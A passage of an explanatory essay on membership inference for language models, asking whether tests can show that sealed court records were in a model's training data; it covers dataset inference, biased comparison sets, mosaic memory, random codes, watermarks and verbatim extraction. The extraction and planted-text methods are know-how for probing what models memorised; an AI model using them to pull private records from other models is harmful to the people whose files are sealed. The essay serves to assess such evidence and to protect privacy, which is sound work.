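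Real experiments give similar results when the base rate is realistic. Banaei and colleagues calculated that if 0.2% of candidates were members, 0.8% of positive results would be correct at a 1% false positive rate, even with their perfect reference. In the experiment by Hayes and colleagues, half the candidates were members, which helps explain why as many as 713 of the top 1,000 were. At that success rate, a top score multiplies the odds of membership by about 2.5. If 1 in 1,000 candidates were members, the same scores would be right about 0.25% of the time.

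Jebreel and Sánchez also found that testers cannot set the threshold as precisely as published results imply. Researchers usually choose it from the target model's scores on documents whose status they know, but an outsider must choose it from the reference models and hope that it carries over. When Jebreel and Sánchez used reference models to set the threshold for a well-trained image classifier, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001%, the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely from model to model. On average, 91% of positive results were correct at a base rate of 1 in 10, but only 67% at 1 in 100. With a threshold taken from the target model's own scores, all of them would have been correct.

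Repeated runs at these extreme thresholds also flagged quite different sets of examples, although the rankings of examples by score were steadier. LiRA is still the best general method available. But its most impressive figures come from settings that favour the tester, and the precision needed for an accusation about a single document holds up worst in other settings.

### The tester must already hold the text

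A tester needs the text of a document to calculate a model's loss on it. In most membership disputes the tester has the text, as when a novelist suspects a developer of copying her book. The parties to a sealed case, their lawyers and the court have the sealed record, but an outsider who pieced together its contents from dockets, judgments and news reports does not have its text.

An outsider without the sealed document would first have to reconstruct its text, and the mosaic effect rarely reveals enough to do that. A judgment may reveal that a declaration mentions a faulty valve, and subtraction may reveal a 90-month prison sentence, but neither gives the document's wording. A model's loss is computed token by token, so it depends on the exact wording. If the outsider wrote a plausible version of the declaration and tested that, they would be measuring the model's loss on their own text.

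Fragments of a document help only a little. Banaei and colleagues used their perfect reference to score the openings of scientific papers at least 4,096 tokens long. The first 16 tokens gave an AUC of 0.587, and the first 4,096 gave 0.726. Text beyond that added almost nothing. Testing a model on a single sentence that a newspaper quoted from a sealed exhibit would therefore give very weak evidence of whether the exhibit was in its training data.

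Even a party who has the document may have a different version of its text from the one used in training. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers into training data as LaTeX, the typesetting code many scientists write in, and then measured the loss on text taken from the PDF of the same paper. The effect was about 35% as large as on the LaTeX, though this estimate is uncertain, with a range of 10% to 53%. A lawyer's word-processor file may similarly differ from the text that a developer's software extracted from a scanned court PDF, with its page numbers, stamps and misread characters. A careful tester would try several versions and account for the added chance of a false positive.

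The tester also needs the probability the model assigns to each token. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for a model whose parameters are public, and some commercial services report them. The tests described so far don't work on a chatbot that returns only text.

*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) tests whether a model's training data included a named entity without needing the text, by asking the model questions about the entity and examining its answers. The questions come in several styles, including repeated and deliberately misleading ones. In one set of experiments, the AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the question style and scoring method. The test worked less well on a model with 72 billion parameters than on one with 7 billion, which the test's developers attribute to larger models spreading what they learn about an entity across many parameters.

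However, this method tests for mentions of a person or thing, and a sealed record may be only one of many documents that mention them. If a model's answers indicate that its training data mentioned a company, the source could be the sealed exhibit, the public judgment in the same case or the company's own website. A party who holds the sealed text can at least test for its exact wording. Anyone else would have to reconstruct the document first, and would by then have learned most of what the seal was meant to hide. A positive result would add only that a copy had reached the developer.

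## Combining weak evidence from many documents

One filing gives a tester very little evidence of membership, but someone who suspects that a developer trained on a whole docket or archive can test hundreds of filings. Combining the filings' membership scores strengthens the evidence much more slowly than combining public clues about a person, each of which rules out most of the remaining candidates. The combined scores also describe the filings as a group, whereas the details in a judgment all describe one person.

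### How scores add up

Suppose a test gives members slightly higher scores than non-members on average, and the scores in each group follow bell curves of the same width. When a tester averages the scores of K passages, the gap between the two groups stays the same, while the random variation shrinks by a factor of √K. Homer's test for one person's DNA in a mixture uses the same principle. If the passages are independent,

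AUC for K passages = Φ(√K × Φ⁻¹(AUC for one passage)).

Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. It gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point a given number of standard deviations from the centre, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into that number.

An AUC of 0.528 for one passage means that members score about a tenth of a standard deviation higher than non-members. Φ⁻¹(0.528) is 0.070 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so √K must be about 18 to reach an AUC of 0.9, which takes about 330 passages. Small changes in the starting figure make a large difference:

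| AUC for one passage | Independent passages needed for an AUC of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 2,600 |
| 0.528 | 330 |
| 0.557 | 80 |
| 0.60 | 26 |

Even an AUC of 0.9 is modest for a test used to support an accusation. With 330 such passages and a false positive rate of 1%, the test would detect only about 30% of the collections a developer had used. Detecting 80% would take about 1,000 passages.

### Dataset inference

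The usual method for pooling scores is called dataset inference. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, adapted it to language models. In their example, a writer suspects that a developer trained on a published book, and a neutral arbiter runs the test:

1. The writer supplies passages from the book and a comparison set that the developer cannot have seen, such as unpublished drafts.
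2. The arbiter splits both sets in half and runs 52 membership tests on every passage. Some use the model's loss, while others measure how the loss changes after small edits to the text.
3. On the first halves, the arbiter fits a formula that weights the 52 scores so as to separate the book from the drafts as well as possible.
4. The arbiter applies that formula to the second halves, giving each passage one combined score, and uses a t-test to check whether the two averages differ by more than chance would explain.

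The split matters because weights fitted to a set of passages partly reflect chance features of those passages. The t-test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the model had not trained on the book.

Maini and colleagues tried this on Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. The Pile's makers had held out a random sample of it from training, which makes a nearly ideal comparison set. With 1,000 passages, the method detected training on each of 20 subsets of the Pile, and about 100 passages were enough for more than half of them. It raised no false alarms when the researchers compared two sets that were both outside the training data.

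Their threshold was a p-value of 0.1, at which up to one in ten collections not used in training would test positive even under perfect conditions. That is too loose for a legal dispute. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025), which applies the method to models that generate sound, uses 0.01.

### From one sentence to 500 documents

In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) measured how much pooling helps at each scale. They fitted the weights on 1,000 passages known to be in the training data and 1,000 known to be outside it, then compared each text's scores with those of known non-members. The table shows the AUC for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. A "paragraph" here is a stretch of up to 2,048 tokens.

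| Text tested | Scientific papers (arXiv) | Wikipedia | Hacker News | Court opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| One paragraph | 0.528 | 0.523 | 0.511 | 0.526 |
| One document | 0.697 | 0.560 | 0.513 | 0.538 |
| 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.844 | 0.709 | 0.551 |

Pooling documents turned an almost useless test into a fairly good one for scientific papers. Court opinions from CourtListener had a paragraph score almost as high as the papers did, but the test remained close to guessing even when 500 opinions were pooled. The results also varied a lot over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.126 for the 500 court opinions and 0.34 for Hacker News, so for some sources a single run could have supported either conclusion.

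These figures are for models that had trained on each document about once. Puerto and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on additional Wikipedia articles for four passes. Testing one paragraph gave an AUC of only 0.577, but testing 500 articles together gave 0.997. For another model, fine-tuned to answer questions, the AUC was 0.793 for a single sentence and 0.993 for a set of 20 questions. If an institution fine-tuned a model on its own closed files, tests on the whole collection could therefore clearly show that the model had trained on it, even where tests on individual passages find little.

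### Why real passages add less than the formula predicts

The formula closely matches the result for 500 scientific papers, but only when each paper is counted as one passage. Starting from an AUC of 0.528, it predicts 0.942 for 500 passages, and the measured figure was 0.943. However, the papers average about 14,000 tokens, or seven passages of 2,048 tokens, and for 3,500 independent passages the formula predicts an AUC above 0.999. The starting figure is also uncertain. The full results give 0.557 for a paragraph of these papers, which would also put the prediction for 500 passages above 0.999.

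Given the document score of 0.697, 500 papers provided only as much evidence as about nine independent papers would. For court opinions, the formula predicts a score of 0.93 even with one passage from each opinion, but the measured score was 0.551, which is what four independent passages would give.

The main reason to expect such a shortfall is that passages from one source are not independent. Two pages of the same opinion share an author, a subject and a vocabulary, and a model that finds one page unusually easy to predict will probably find the other easy too. Averaging cancels the accidents that differ between passages and leaves the ones they share. If a fraction ρ of the variation in scores is common to all passages in a collection, K passages are worth only

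K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

independent ones, and that number can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 1%, no collection is worth more than 100 independent passages, however large it is:

| Passages | AUC if independent | AUC if 1% of the variation is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.528 | 0.528 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 330 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 3,500 | above 0.999 | 0.76 |

Banaei and colleagues measured a similar effect within long documents. In their controlled experiment with OLMo 2, chance variation between tokens accounted for only 9% of the variation in results for scientific papers. The rest came from differences between whole papers, and reading more of the same paper does not reduce those differences. For short web pages and forum posts, chance variation between tokens accounted for 45%, so additional text would help more.

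The formula's other assumption, that scores follow bell curves of equal width, also fails. Banaei and colleagues drew documents independently and used a nearly perfect reference model. The AUC rose from 0.767 for one document to 0.949 for ten and 0.990 for twenty, while the formula predicts 0.989 for ten and 0.999 for twenty. The gap probably arises because scores vary much more for scientific papers than for forum posts, so a few extreme papers dominate the average. Puerto and colleagues found that a test based on ranks, which extreme values affect less, raised the result for 500 court opinions from 0.551 to 0.594, though this difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

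Still, pooling helped a great deal under Banaei and colleagues' conditions. With their perfect reference, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect the insertion 80% of the time at a 5% false positive rate. The same level of detection took 14 pairs with the run that had the data in a different order, and 87 with the earlier published model, which an outsider could obtain.

### When the comparison set is different

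Dependence makes pooled evidence weaker than it looks, but a difference between the suspect collection and the comparison set is more dangerous, because it can produce evidence of training when none occurred. The test detects any consistent gap between the two sets of scores, and the evidence from a gap caused by writing style grows with √K just as it does for a gap caused by training. A harmless difference that gives an AUC of 0.51 for one passage will give 0.9 after 2,600 independent passages, even if the developer used neither collection. Dataset inference is especially vulnerable because it chooses the weights that best separate the two sets, whatever the reason for the difference.

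Dates have caused this problem repeatedly. Meeus, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*, reported an AUC of 0.856 for detecting whole books. They later added a note that the result might reflect differences between the older books used as members and the newer ones used as non-members. Maini and colleagues showed how this happens with two sets of Wikipedia pages, one from before 2023 and one from after. The model had trained on neither set, but a well-known membership test still told them apart with an AUC of 0.7.

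Randomly dividing documents into suspect and comparison sets does not always prevent false positives in dataset inference. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) randomly divided one blogger's posts into three groups. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on one group and ran dataset inference on the other two, treating one as the suspect set. The test falsely identified the suspect set as training data, with a p-value of 0.002 using five passages per post and below 0.001 using more. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to small differences in topic between the groups. Dependence between passages from the same post probably contributed too, since the t-test treats 25 passages from one post as 25 independent pieces of evidence.

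One way to get a comparison set is to generate it. A small model, trained on part of the suspect collection, writes new endings for the remaining passages. One classifier tries to distinguish real endings from generated ones by their text alone, while another also receives the membership scores. Only the amount by which the second classifier outperforms the first counts as evidence of training.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested this remedy, ordinary dataset inference and a third method under more realistic conditions, checking whether models had trained on the question sets used to evaluate them. Only 201 of the 335 tests gave the right answer, counting inconclusive results as failures. The generated comparison sets needed far more text than most collections contain. When the generator learned from 2,000 documents, a classifier could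 usually tell the generated text from the real text without any membership scores, and the method was right in 12 of 32 cases. When the generator learned from nearly the whole source, the method was right in 23.

Ordinary dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 cases on the Pile, which has a random split. On OLMo 2 models, it flagged the training portions of all three question sets at all three model sizes, although the developer had trained on only one of the sets. Its positive results therefore didn't show which set the models had trained on. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test portions of such sets differ in difficulty or style.

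In the most extreme example, Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers with forum posts, none of which they had inserted. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Most of the text they had inserted was other scientific papers, which improved the model on papers in general. That improvement was almost twice as large as the effect of training on a particular paper.

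Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, object even to using unpublished drafts for comparison. A final version is usually more polished than its drafts, and other people quote it after publication, so a model may assign its wording a higher probability without having trained on the document. The same problem would arise if a judge quoted a brief in a public opinion and later sealed the brief.

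### What pooling could show about court records

Pooling suits questions such as whether a developer trained on a particular archive, a large docket or a batch of leaked files. The tester still needs the documents' text and the model's token probabilities, and pooling also requires a good comparison set. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a version that uses the model's text output instead of token probabilities, but it does not work if the developer trained on fewer than half of the documents.

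The ideal comparison set would be sealed records that never left the court's custody and that match the suspect files in court, year, case type, document type and form of text. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes a set of CourtListener opinions whose compilers corrected scanning errors and removed boilerplate. If a test compared these cleaned opinions with a court's raw files, its results would reflect the cleaning as well as any effect of training.

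Suppose an archive copied 200 exhibits before judges sealed them, and a court wants to know whether a developer trained on the archive's copies. The court could pair each exhibit with a similar one from the same year that a judge sealed on the day of filing. But judges may have sealed those exhibits at once for reasons related to their content, so the two groups may differ. The 2025 breach poses a similar problem. The intruders reportedly searched for espionage and money laundering cases, so the files they left behind would be on other subjects. A court could check for such differences by running the same test on a model whose developer finished collecting data before the exhibits existed, since any positive result there would be false.

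Even a sound positive result for a collection doesn't establish whether a particular record was in the training data. Suppose a docket has 500 filings, three of them sealed. If a developer trained only on the 497 public filings, the average score would fall by less than 1% of the membership effect, which is too little to detect. To learn about the sealed filings, the court would have to test them separately, and three documents may not be enough. A two-page sealed order contains perhaps two passages, for which the formula gives an AUC of about 0.54.

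It is also hard to detect training on a small part of a large collection. If the developer trained on only a fraction f of the files, the average gap shrinks to f times its full size, and the tester needs 1/f² times as many passages. For a tenth of the files, the tester needs 33,000 passages instead of 330. Puerto and colleagues saw this effect in their question-answering model. When half the questions in a set were unfamiliar, their test called the set a member only half the time.

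Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often wrongly flag records that closely resemble one in the training data. They describe how a developer could respond in front of a judge or jury by showing that the test also flags similar records that nobody had used. They concluded that the tests can identify groups of similar records that a model has memorised, but cannot reliably identify which record in the group was in the training data. For a sealed plea agreement that follows a district's standard form, the group would include every other agreement on that form.

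A collection-level result can still support a conclusion about one record if separate evidence links the record to the collection. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) notes that developers tend to gather text in bulk from particular sources, so related documents often enter the training data together. If pooling shows that a developer trained on an archive, and the archive's logs show that it held a particular exhibit when the developer copied it, then the exhibit was probably in the training data, though filters may have removed it. The step from the archive to the exhibit depends on the logs, and the exhibit's own membership score adds almost nothing.

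Courts could make future tests much more reliable by adding a random code to each sealed document. Zhang and colleagues recommend this approach for publishers because all the codes a publisher could have chosen serve as a comparison set. If a model never trained on the documents, each true code has an even chance of ranking in the top half of the possible codes. Chance alone would put at least 60 of 100 true codes there only about 3% of the time. Nobody would quote a meaningless code in a news report, so public discussion of the case would not affect the result. But courts would have to add the codes before a leak, and a positive result from 100 documents would again be evidence about the group rather than any one document.

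## Why a model can know a sealed fact without having seen the sealed record

People repeat much of what is in a court file, though not details such as random codes. Judges quote briefs in their opinions, reporters summarise exhibits, and lawyers reuse each other's wording. A model can therefore output facts from a sealed record even if its developer never had a copy, and the record can score high on a membership test for the same reason.

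### Where the model could have got the fact

A correct answer about sealed facts is stronger evidence that the model was trained on the sealed record if no public text reveals the same facts. The table gives an invented court example for each combination.

| | Public text reveals the facts | No public text reveals the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Record in the training data | An archive copied a heater company's internal report before the judge sealed it. The judge's opinion says that the company knew of the fault. | An archive copied a settlement agreement the day before the judge sealed it. Nobody has published the amount. |
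| Record not in the training data | The judge sealed the report on the day of filing, but the opinion says that the company knew, and a trade magazine names the valve supplier. | The judge sealed a psychiatric evaluation on the day of filing, and nobody has written about it. |

A model could answer correctly that the heater company knew of the fault whether or not the report was in the model's training data. Suppose a model trained on the report would answer correctly 90% of the time, and a model trained only on the court opinion and press coverage 80% of the time. A correct answer is then very weak evidence that the report was in the training data, because it multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1.

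The settlement amount is a better test. Suppose a model that trained once on the agreement would give the right figure 5% of the time, while a model that never trained on it would guess right only 0.1% of the time. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that the model trained on the agreement by 50. If the probability was 10% beforehand, it rises to 85%, but if it was 0.1%, it rises to only about 5%. The fact also has to be hard to guess. Models often invent an answer when they don't know, and on a yes-or-no question about the psychiatric evaluation, an invented answer would be right about half the time.

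A tester can't easily show that no public text reveals a fact, because some texts may reveal it only in combination. The opinion calls the valve's maker "Supplier A" and the magazine never mentions the lawsuit, but a model trained on both might connect them, as a reader could. Texts published after the developer collected its data don't count, so the tester also needs the publication and collection dates.

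Facts can also reach a developer through documents that are neither public nor part of the court file. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026) gives the example of a team on a confidential project in which one member asks a chatbot to improve an email, another to rewrite slides and another to draft talking points. Lawyers could do the same with documents that discuss a sealed exhibit. If the chatbot's provider trained on those conversations, a model might learn what was in the exhibit even though nobody had uploaded the exhibit.

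### Mosaic memory

Membership tests measure how well a model predicts a text's exact wording, so similar wording elsewhere in the training data can affect the results. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measures this influence. The paper uses "mosaic memory" to mean a model's ability to memorise a passage by assembling it from similar passages, whereas the mosaic effect concerns what people can work out from separate items.

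The researchers had a language model write 200 passages of 100 tokens each, and flipped a coin for each one. On heads, they inserted the passage into a public-domain book with nine fuzzy duplicates, which are copies with some of the words changed. They trained an existing model further on the books, ran a membership test on all 200 passages and calculated the AUC. Then they repeated the training with exact copies, adding one more each time, to find how many produced the same AUC. This showed how much one fuzzy duplicate contributed to the AUC, as a fraction of an exact copy. The table shows results for GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters.

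| Change to the 100-token passage | Value in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced with words that fit the context | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| 50 tokens replaced with words that fit the context | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.13 |

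Two copies with a tenth of their words changed therefore increased memorisation more than one exact copy did. Three other small models gave similar results, and across the experiments the researchers estimated that a close fuzzy duplicate contributed up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy.

The effect comes mainly from wording and only slightly from meaning. Copies with 15 tokens replaced at random contributed more than any of the paraphrases, even though random replacement damages a passage's meaning and the paraphrases preserved it. The paraphrases that contributed most also kept the most of the original phrasing. GPT-4o's paraphrases shared an average of 29 four-token sequences with the original, and Llama's shared about 8. Shilov and colleagues found the reliance on wording surprising, given how well models handle meaning in other tasks. They note that the balance might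 differ in larger models trained from scratch.

The training data also included the original passage whenever it included the fuzzy duplicates, so the experiment shows how similar texts strengthen the memory of a passage the model trained on. It is reasonable to expect similar texts to raise the score of a passage the model never trained on, but the table's figures don't measure that case, which matters for sealed records.

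### Quotations, redacted copies and news reports

Public quotations can make a sealed filing look like training data, if a finding about papers carries over to court filings. Banaei and colleagues found that the average gain from training grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 nats per token for a paper inserted once to 0.159 for one inserted eight times. Suppose that public web pages quote a tenth of a sealed brief, and each quotation appears ten times. If the gain is proportional to the number of copies, the quoted tenth gains ten times as much as it would from one exposure, and the average gain over the whole brief is the same as if the developer had trained on all of it once. A tester who looks only at the average can't distinguish the two cases.

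Training on the brief raises the membership score throughout, while training on public quotations from it raises the score only for the quoted passages. The tester should therefore search for public quotations, remove those passages and test the rest. A long filing will still have enough text left, because a test needs only a few thousand tokens.

Redacted filings are a harder case. When a court publishes a brief with a few names and sums blacked out, the public version is a fuzzy duplicate of the sealed one, often a very close one, so any test on the whole text will mostly detect the public version. Only the hidden words distinguish the two, and there may be just a dozen of them, some easy to guess from context.

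A news report that paraphrases a filing should raise the filing's score much less than one that quotes it. The paraphrase can still teach a model the facts, and it raises the probability of the names and figures that appear in both texts. A model may therefore answer questions about a sealed case very well while its loss on the sealed text is unremarkable. Conversely, a much-quoted paragraph can score highly in a model that gives wrong answers about the case.

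Forgetting further weakens the link between having seen a sealed record and knowing a fact in it. Banaei and colleagues measured the effect of each inserted document at intervals during training. Documents inserted during the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. Measured by time since insertion, the effect fell to 39% of its peak after 4,000 to 6,000 updates. The effect of a single copy of a sealed exhibit would fade in this way, while a widely reported fact would keep recurring in other documents. So even if the exhibit was in the training data, the model's output about it may come almost entirely from press coverage.

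### Similar records that nobody used

A membership test can also mistake a record for one that resembles it. Rezaei and Liu showed this with image classifiers. They took the pictures that a test had most confidently identified as training data, then searched a separate public collection for similar pictures of the same kind of object, none of which the classifier had trained on. With a small network trained on a standard set of photographs, the LiRA test wrongly flagged 1.1% of the similar pictures, compared with 0.034% of ordinary non-members at the same threshold. With a larger network, the rate rose from 0.011% to 1.1%. On photographs of house numbers, it only tripled.

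If the false positive rate is 32 times as high for similar records, a positive result is only a thirty-second as strong as evidence when a similar record could explain it. Rezaei and Liu compare this with tests of firearm examiners, who made false matches 0.02% of the time when the gun that fired the bullet was always among the options and 1.5% of the time when it might be missing. Membership experiments usually include all the true members, but a litigant's sealed record may never have been used to train the model.

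They recommend measuring errors on the relevant population, as DNA analysts do when they calculate the chance of a random match within a person's own ethnic group. For a sealed plea agreement, that population is other agreements on the same form. The experiments covered only images, so the size of the increase for court documents is unknown, but the gain that Banaei and colleagues saw in papers nobody had inserted suggests an increase there too.

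One response is to count close matches as members, so that a positive result means only that the record or something similar was in the training data. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really is a Member?* that membership tests remain unreliable under this looser definition, because someone who adds misleading text to the training data can reverse the results.

### Why the error rate is unknown for commercial models

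Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that membership tests on a commercial model cannot prove that a document was in its training data, because nobody can put a limit on the tests' false positive rate. They imagine a developer who has collected a document and flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training the model. The false positive rate is the chance that the test calls the document a member if it was removed. Estimating this rate would require training many models without the document. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the training method, and the training would cost too much even if they did.

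Testers usually measure the false positive rate on other documents, which can differ from the rate for the document in question. Suppose that, because of randomness in training, half of all models trained without a certain affidavit would still have a low loss on it. A test that treats low loss as a sign of membership then has a 50% false positive rate for that affidavit. If the same models have a high loss on every other affidavit, a tester who checks only the others will find a rate of zero.

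Some researchers choose their comparison documents from just after the developer stopped collecting data, and their test documents from just before. That removes most differences in style and subject, but it works only for documents from those few weeks, and few sealed records will date from then. The developer may also have copied the relevant source much earlier, in which case none of the tested documents was in the training data.

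Zhang and colleagues object to comparing a text with its unpublished drafts because publishing a text changes what other people write, and the same objection applies here. They imagine that J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer trains a model on Wikipedia and other freely licensed pages but on none of the novels. The model will still have a lower loss on the published text than on a version with Leo Osborne in it, because the pages it trained on discuss Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require replacing the name everywhere on the web and retraining the model.

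A court filing can have the same effect if it was public for years before a judge sealed it. If newspapers adopted a brief's nickname for the heater fault, every model trained on those newspapers will have a lower loss on the brief. The problem is smaller for a record sealed on the day of filing, because only the parties and the court read it, though lawyers may still discuss it in open court.

### Objections

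Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models whose training is secret, and accept that membership tests are sound when researchers control the data. OLMo 2 falls between these cases because its developer has published the data and the method. Banaei and colleagues compared two of the developer's training runs, which used the same data in different orders. On text that neither run had trained on, the average difference was 0.0001 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0075. The randomness of training was therefore small, and anyone with enough computing power could estimate how a model behaves without a given document. So the claim that nobody can measure a membership test's error rate is too strong for open models.

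However, the test identified few members once Banaei and colleagues limited the expected share of non-members among the documents it named to about 5%. When half the candidates were members, they used their best score and one standard for all document types, and identified an average of 54 of the 4,832 members, along with 3 non-members. When members made up 5% of the candidates or less, they identified essentially none.

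Other researchers have tried to control errors without retraining. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) describes comparing each document's score with the scores of known non-members, estimating how likely a non-member would be to score that way, and adjusting for the number of documents tested. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) also aims to limit the share of false identifications in a whole list. That limit is useful for someone searching an archive, but it does not give the probability of error for one particular document. Any method that relies on known non-members also needs them to resemble the suspected documents, so comparing a heavily quoted brief with briefs that nobody quoted would give misleading results.

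One could also object that Zhang and colleagues set the standard too high. A civil claimant in the United States usually has to show only that something is more likely than not, and the parties can use discovery to ask for the developer's training data, which would settle the question. Rezaei and Liu see a role for membership tests in investigations, where a positive result can justify looking for better evidence. This seems right, but it doesn't make the tests proof. Without a false positive rate, nobody can say whether a positive result makes membership more likely by a factor of two or of 200, and at a low base rate neither would be enough.

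### Random identifiers

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of proof that avoid the problem: random identifiers, watermarks and extraction. Random identifiers have the simplest mathematics. Suppose a clerk draws a code at random from N possible codes and prints it on a sealed record. Later, the court ranks all N codes by a model's loss on each. If the printed code has one of the k lowest losses, the court concludes that it was in the training data.

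If the developer never had the code, the clerk's draw had no influence on the model, so the ranking would have been the same whichever code the clerk had drawn. At most k of the N codes can be in the lowest k places. The clerk was equally likely to draw any of them, so the chance that the true code is one of those k by accident is at most

k / N.

With 1,000 possible codes and k = 10, the false positive rate is at most 1%. If there are too many codes to rank, the court can rank the true code against a random sample of the others. The proof requires no knowledge of the developer's data or method. It also holds for a model with accidental quirks, because the clerk is unlikely to have drawn one of the few codes the model happens to rank highly.

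Sealed records suit this method better than news articles or novels do. If a court gives a record a random, unpublished code, nobody can piece the code together from the facts of the case. Existing case numbers can be guessed or looked up, because clerks assign them in order and print them on public dockets. The court would have to draw the code independently of the docket number and date, leave it off the public docket, and keep its list of codes secure. A positive result proves that some text containing the code was in the training data, and the court's control over the code connects that text to the record. If a lawyer copied the code into an email that leaked, the result could come from the email.

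The proof limits false positives but not misses. A model that trained once on a short code may retain no usable trace of it. Repetition helps. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted 100-token passages in books and further trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. The AUC was 0.59 when a passage appeared once and 0.90 when it appeared ten times in the same book. Printing a code on every page of an exhibit would use the same effect. But the further training used only 100 books. A later paper by Shilov and colleagues reports that in large training runs, planted 100-token passages left a useful trace only after 1,000 repetitions. A code printed on every page of a 40-page exhibit would probably go undetected in a large commercial model, so a negative result would show very little.

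Planted text can also fail to reach the model if developers remove repeated passages before training, but changing a few words in each copy avoids this. In the 2024 experiment, replacing four tokens per copy lowered the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87, and spacing the changes evenly kept the copies from sharing the long identical stretches that common filters detect. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes hidden additions that steer a model's choice of topic, and reports an AUC above 0.86 even after the whole document was paraphrased. A court could hardly add hidden sentences to a party's evidence, but a visible code in the margin would leave the evidence unchanged.

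Some sealed records already contain something close to a random identifier, such as a bank account number. A court could check how highly the model ranks the true number among other possible ones. But banks assign numbers by their own rules and print them on statements and cheques, so a high rank would be weaker proof that the model saw the sealed record than a high rank for a code the court had drawn itself.

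### Watermarks and extraction

A watermark spreads the random choice through the text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and the software that writes or rewrites the document slightly favours green words. A model trained on enough of this text will favour them too. Someone who holds the key can count the green words in the model's output and calculate the probability of finding that many by chance. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which this was possible when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

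The method is hard to apply to sealed records because a court cannot reword an affidavit to favour certain words, and sealed records would make up far less than 5% of a large training set. It fits better where an institution fine-tunes its own model on summaries that its software has written. The institution could watermark the summaries and later check whether a supplier had reused them.

Extraction needs no preparation. If a model outputs a long and unusual passage word for word, the likeliest explanation is that it trained on the passage. Zhang and colleagues express the false positive rate roughly as

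number of prompts tried / number of plausible outputs.

If a 50-token passage could have continued in two equally plausible ways at each token, there are 2^50 possible passages, or about 10^15. A tester who tried a million prompts would then have about one chance in a billion of getting the right one by accident. This estimate is approximate because it assumes that all the outputs are about equally likely. It also explains the usual precautions that prompts should be short and should not contain the passage, and that the passage should be long and hard to predict. A standard clause from a plea agreement is too predictable, because a model may have trained on hundreds of agreements with the same words.

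With a sealed record, the tester also has to check that the passage is not public. If a judge quoted it in an opinion, the model may have memorised the opinion. Extraction proves that the words were in the training data, but only a search for other copies can show that they came from the sealed file. The strongest evidence would be a long extract that the court can match to its own file and that appears nowhere else.

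Such evidence will be rare. Researchers at Stanford and Yale extracted long excerpts of books from four leading commercial models, including the near-complete text of several novels from Claude, according to an Atlantic report carried in beSpacific's *AI's Memorization Crisis*. Famous novels exist in many copies and quotations, but a sealed exhibit may have appeared in the training data only once. The small models that Hayes and colleagues tested were very unlikely to reproduce a document they had trained on only once, so a court can infer almost nothing from a failed extraction.

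### Why removing duplicates does not hide a fact

Developers remove repeated text before training to save computation and because models memorise repeated passages more strongly. A common rule deletes any run of 50 or more tokens that appears elsewhere. This works against a sealed brief that many websites have copied exactly. It does much less against near copies, and nothing against a fact that several reporters have described in their own words, because their articles may share no long run of words.

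Near copies are common even in carefully cleaned collections. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a set of 627 billion tokens whose compilers had already deleted half of the original text as duplicate documents. They chose 100-token passages that still appeared about 1,000 times each. From a scan of 5% of the collection, they estimated that such a passage had, on average, about 3,000 further copies with up to a tenth of the text changed, and more than 20,000 with up to half changed. Most passages will have far fewer, because the researchers chose ones that were repeated often. They trace one set of near copies to a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes, all written to one template. District courts' plea agreements and standard orders also follow templates.

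The 50-token rule would still leave about 2,500 near copies of each of these passages, in which up to a fifth of the text is changed. A stricter rule would remove more of them, but also a lot of useful text. In a collection of judgments, it would delete the statutes and precedents that judges quote in every similar case.

The same problem affects unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget a document. A developer who received a sealing order might adjust the model to raise its loss on the sealed brief, but Shilov and colleagues warn that the model may retain what it learned from similar texts. To remove that too, the developer would have to find all the related texts, including opinions and news reports that remain lawfully public and that the order would not require anyone to suppress.

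### Why private training does not hide it either

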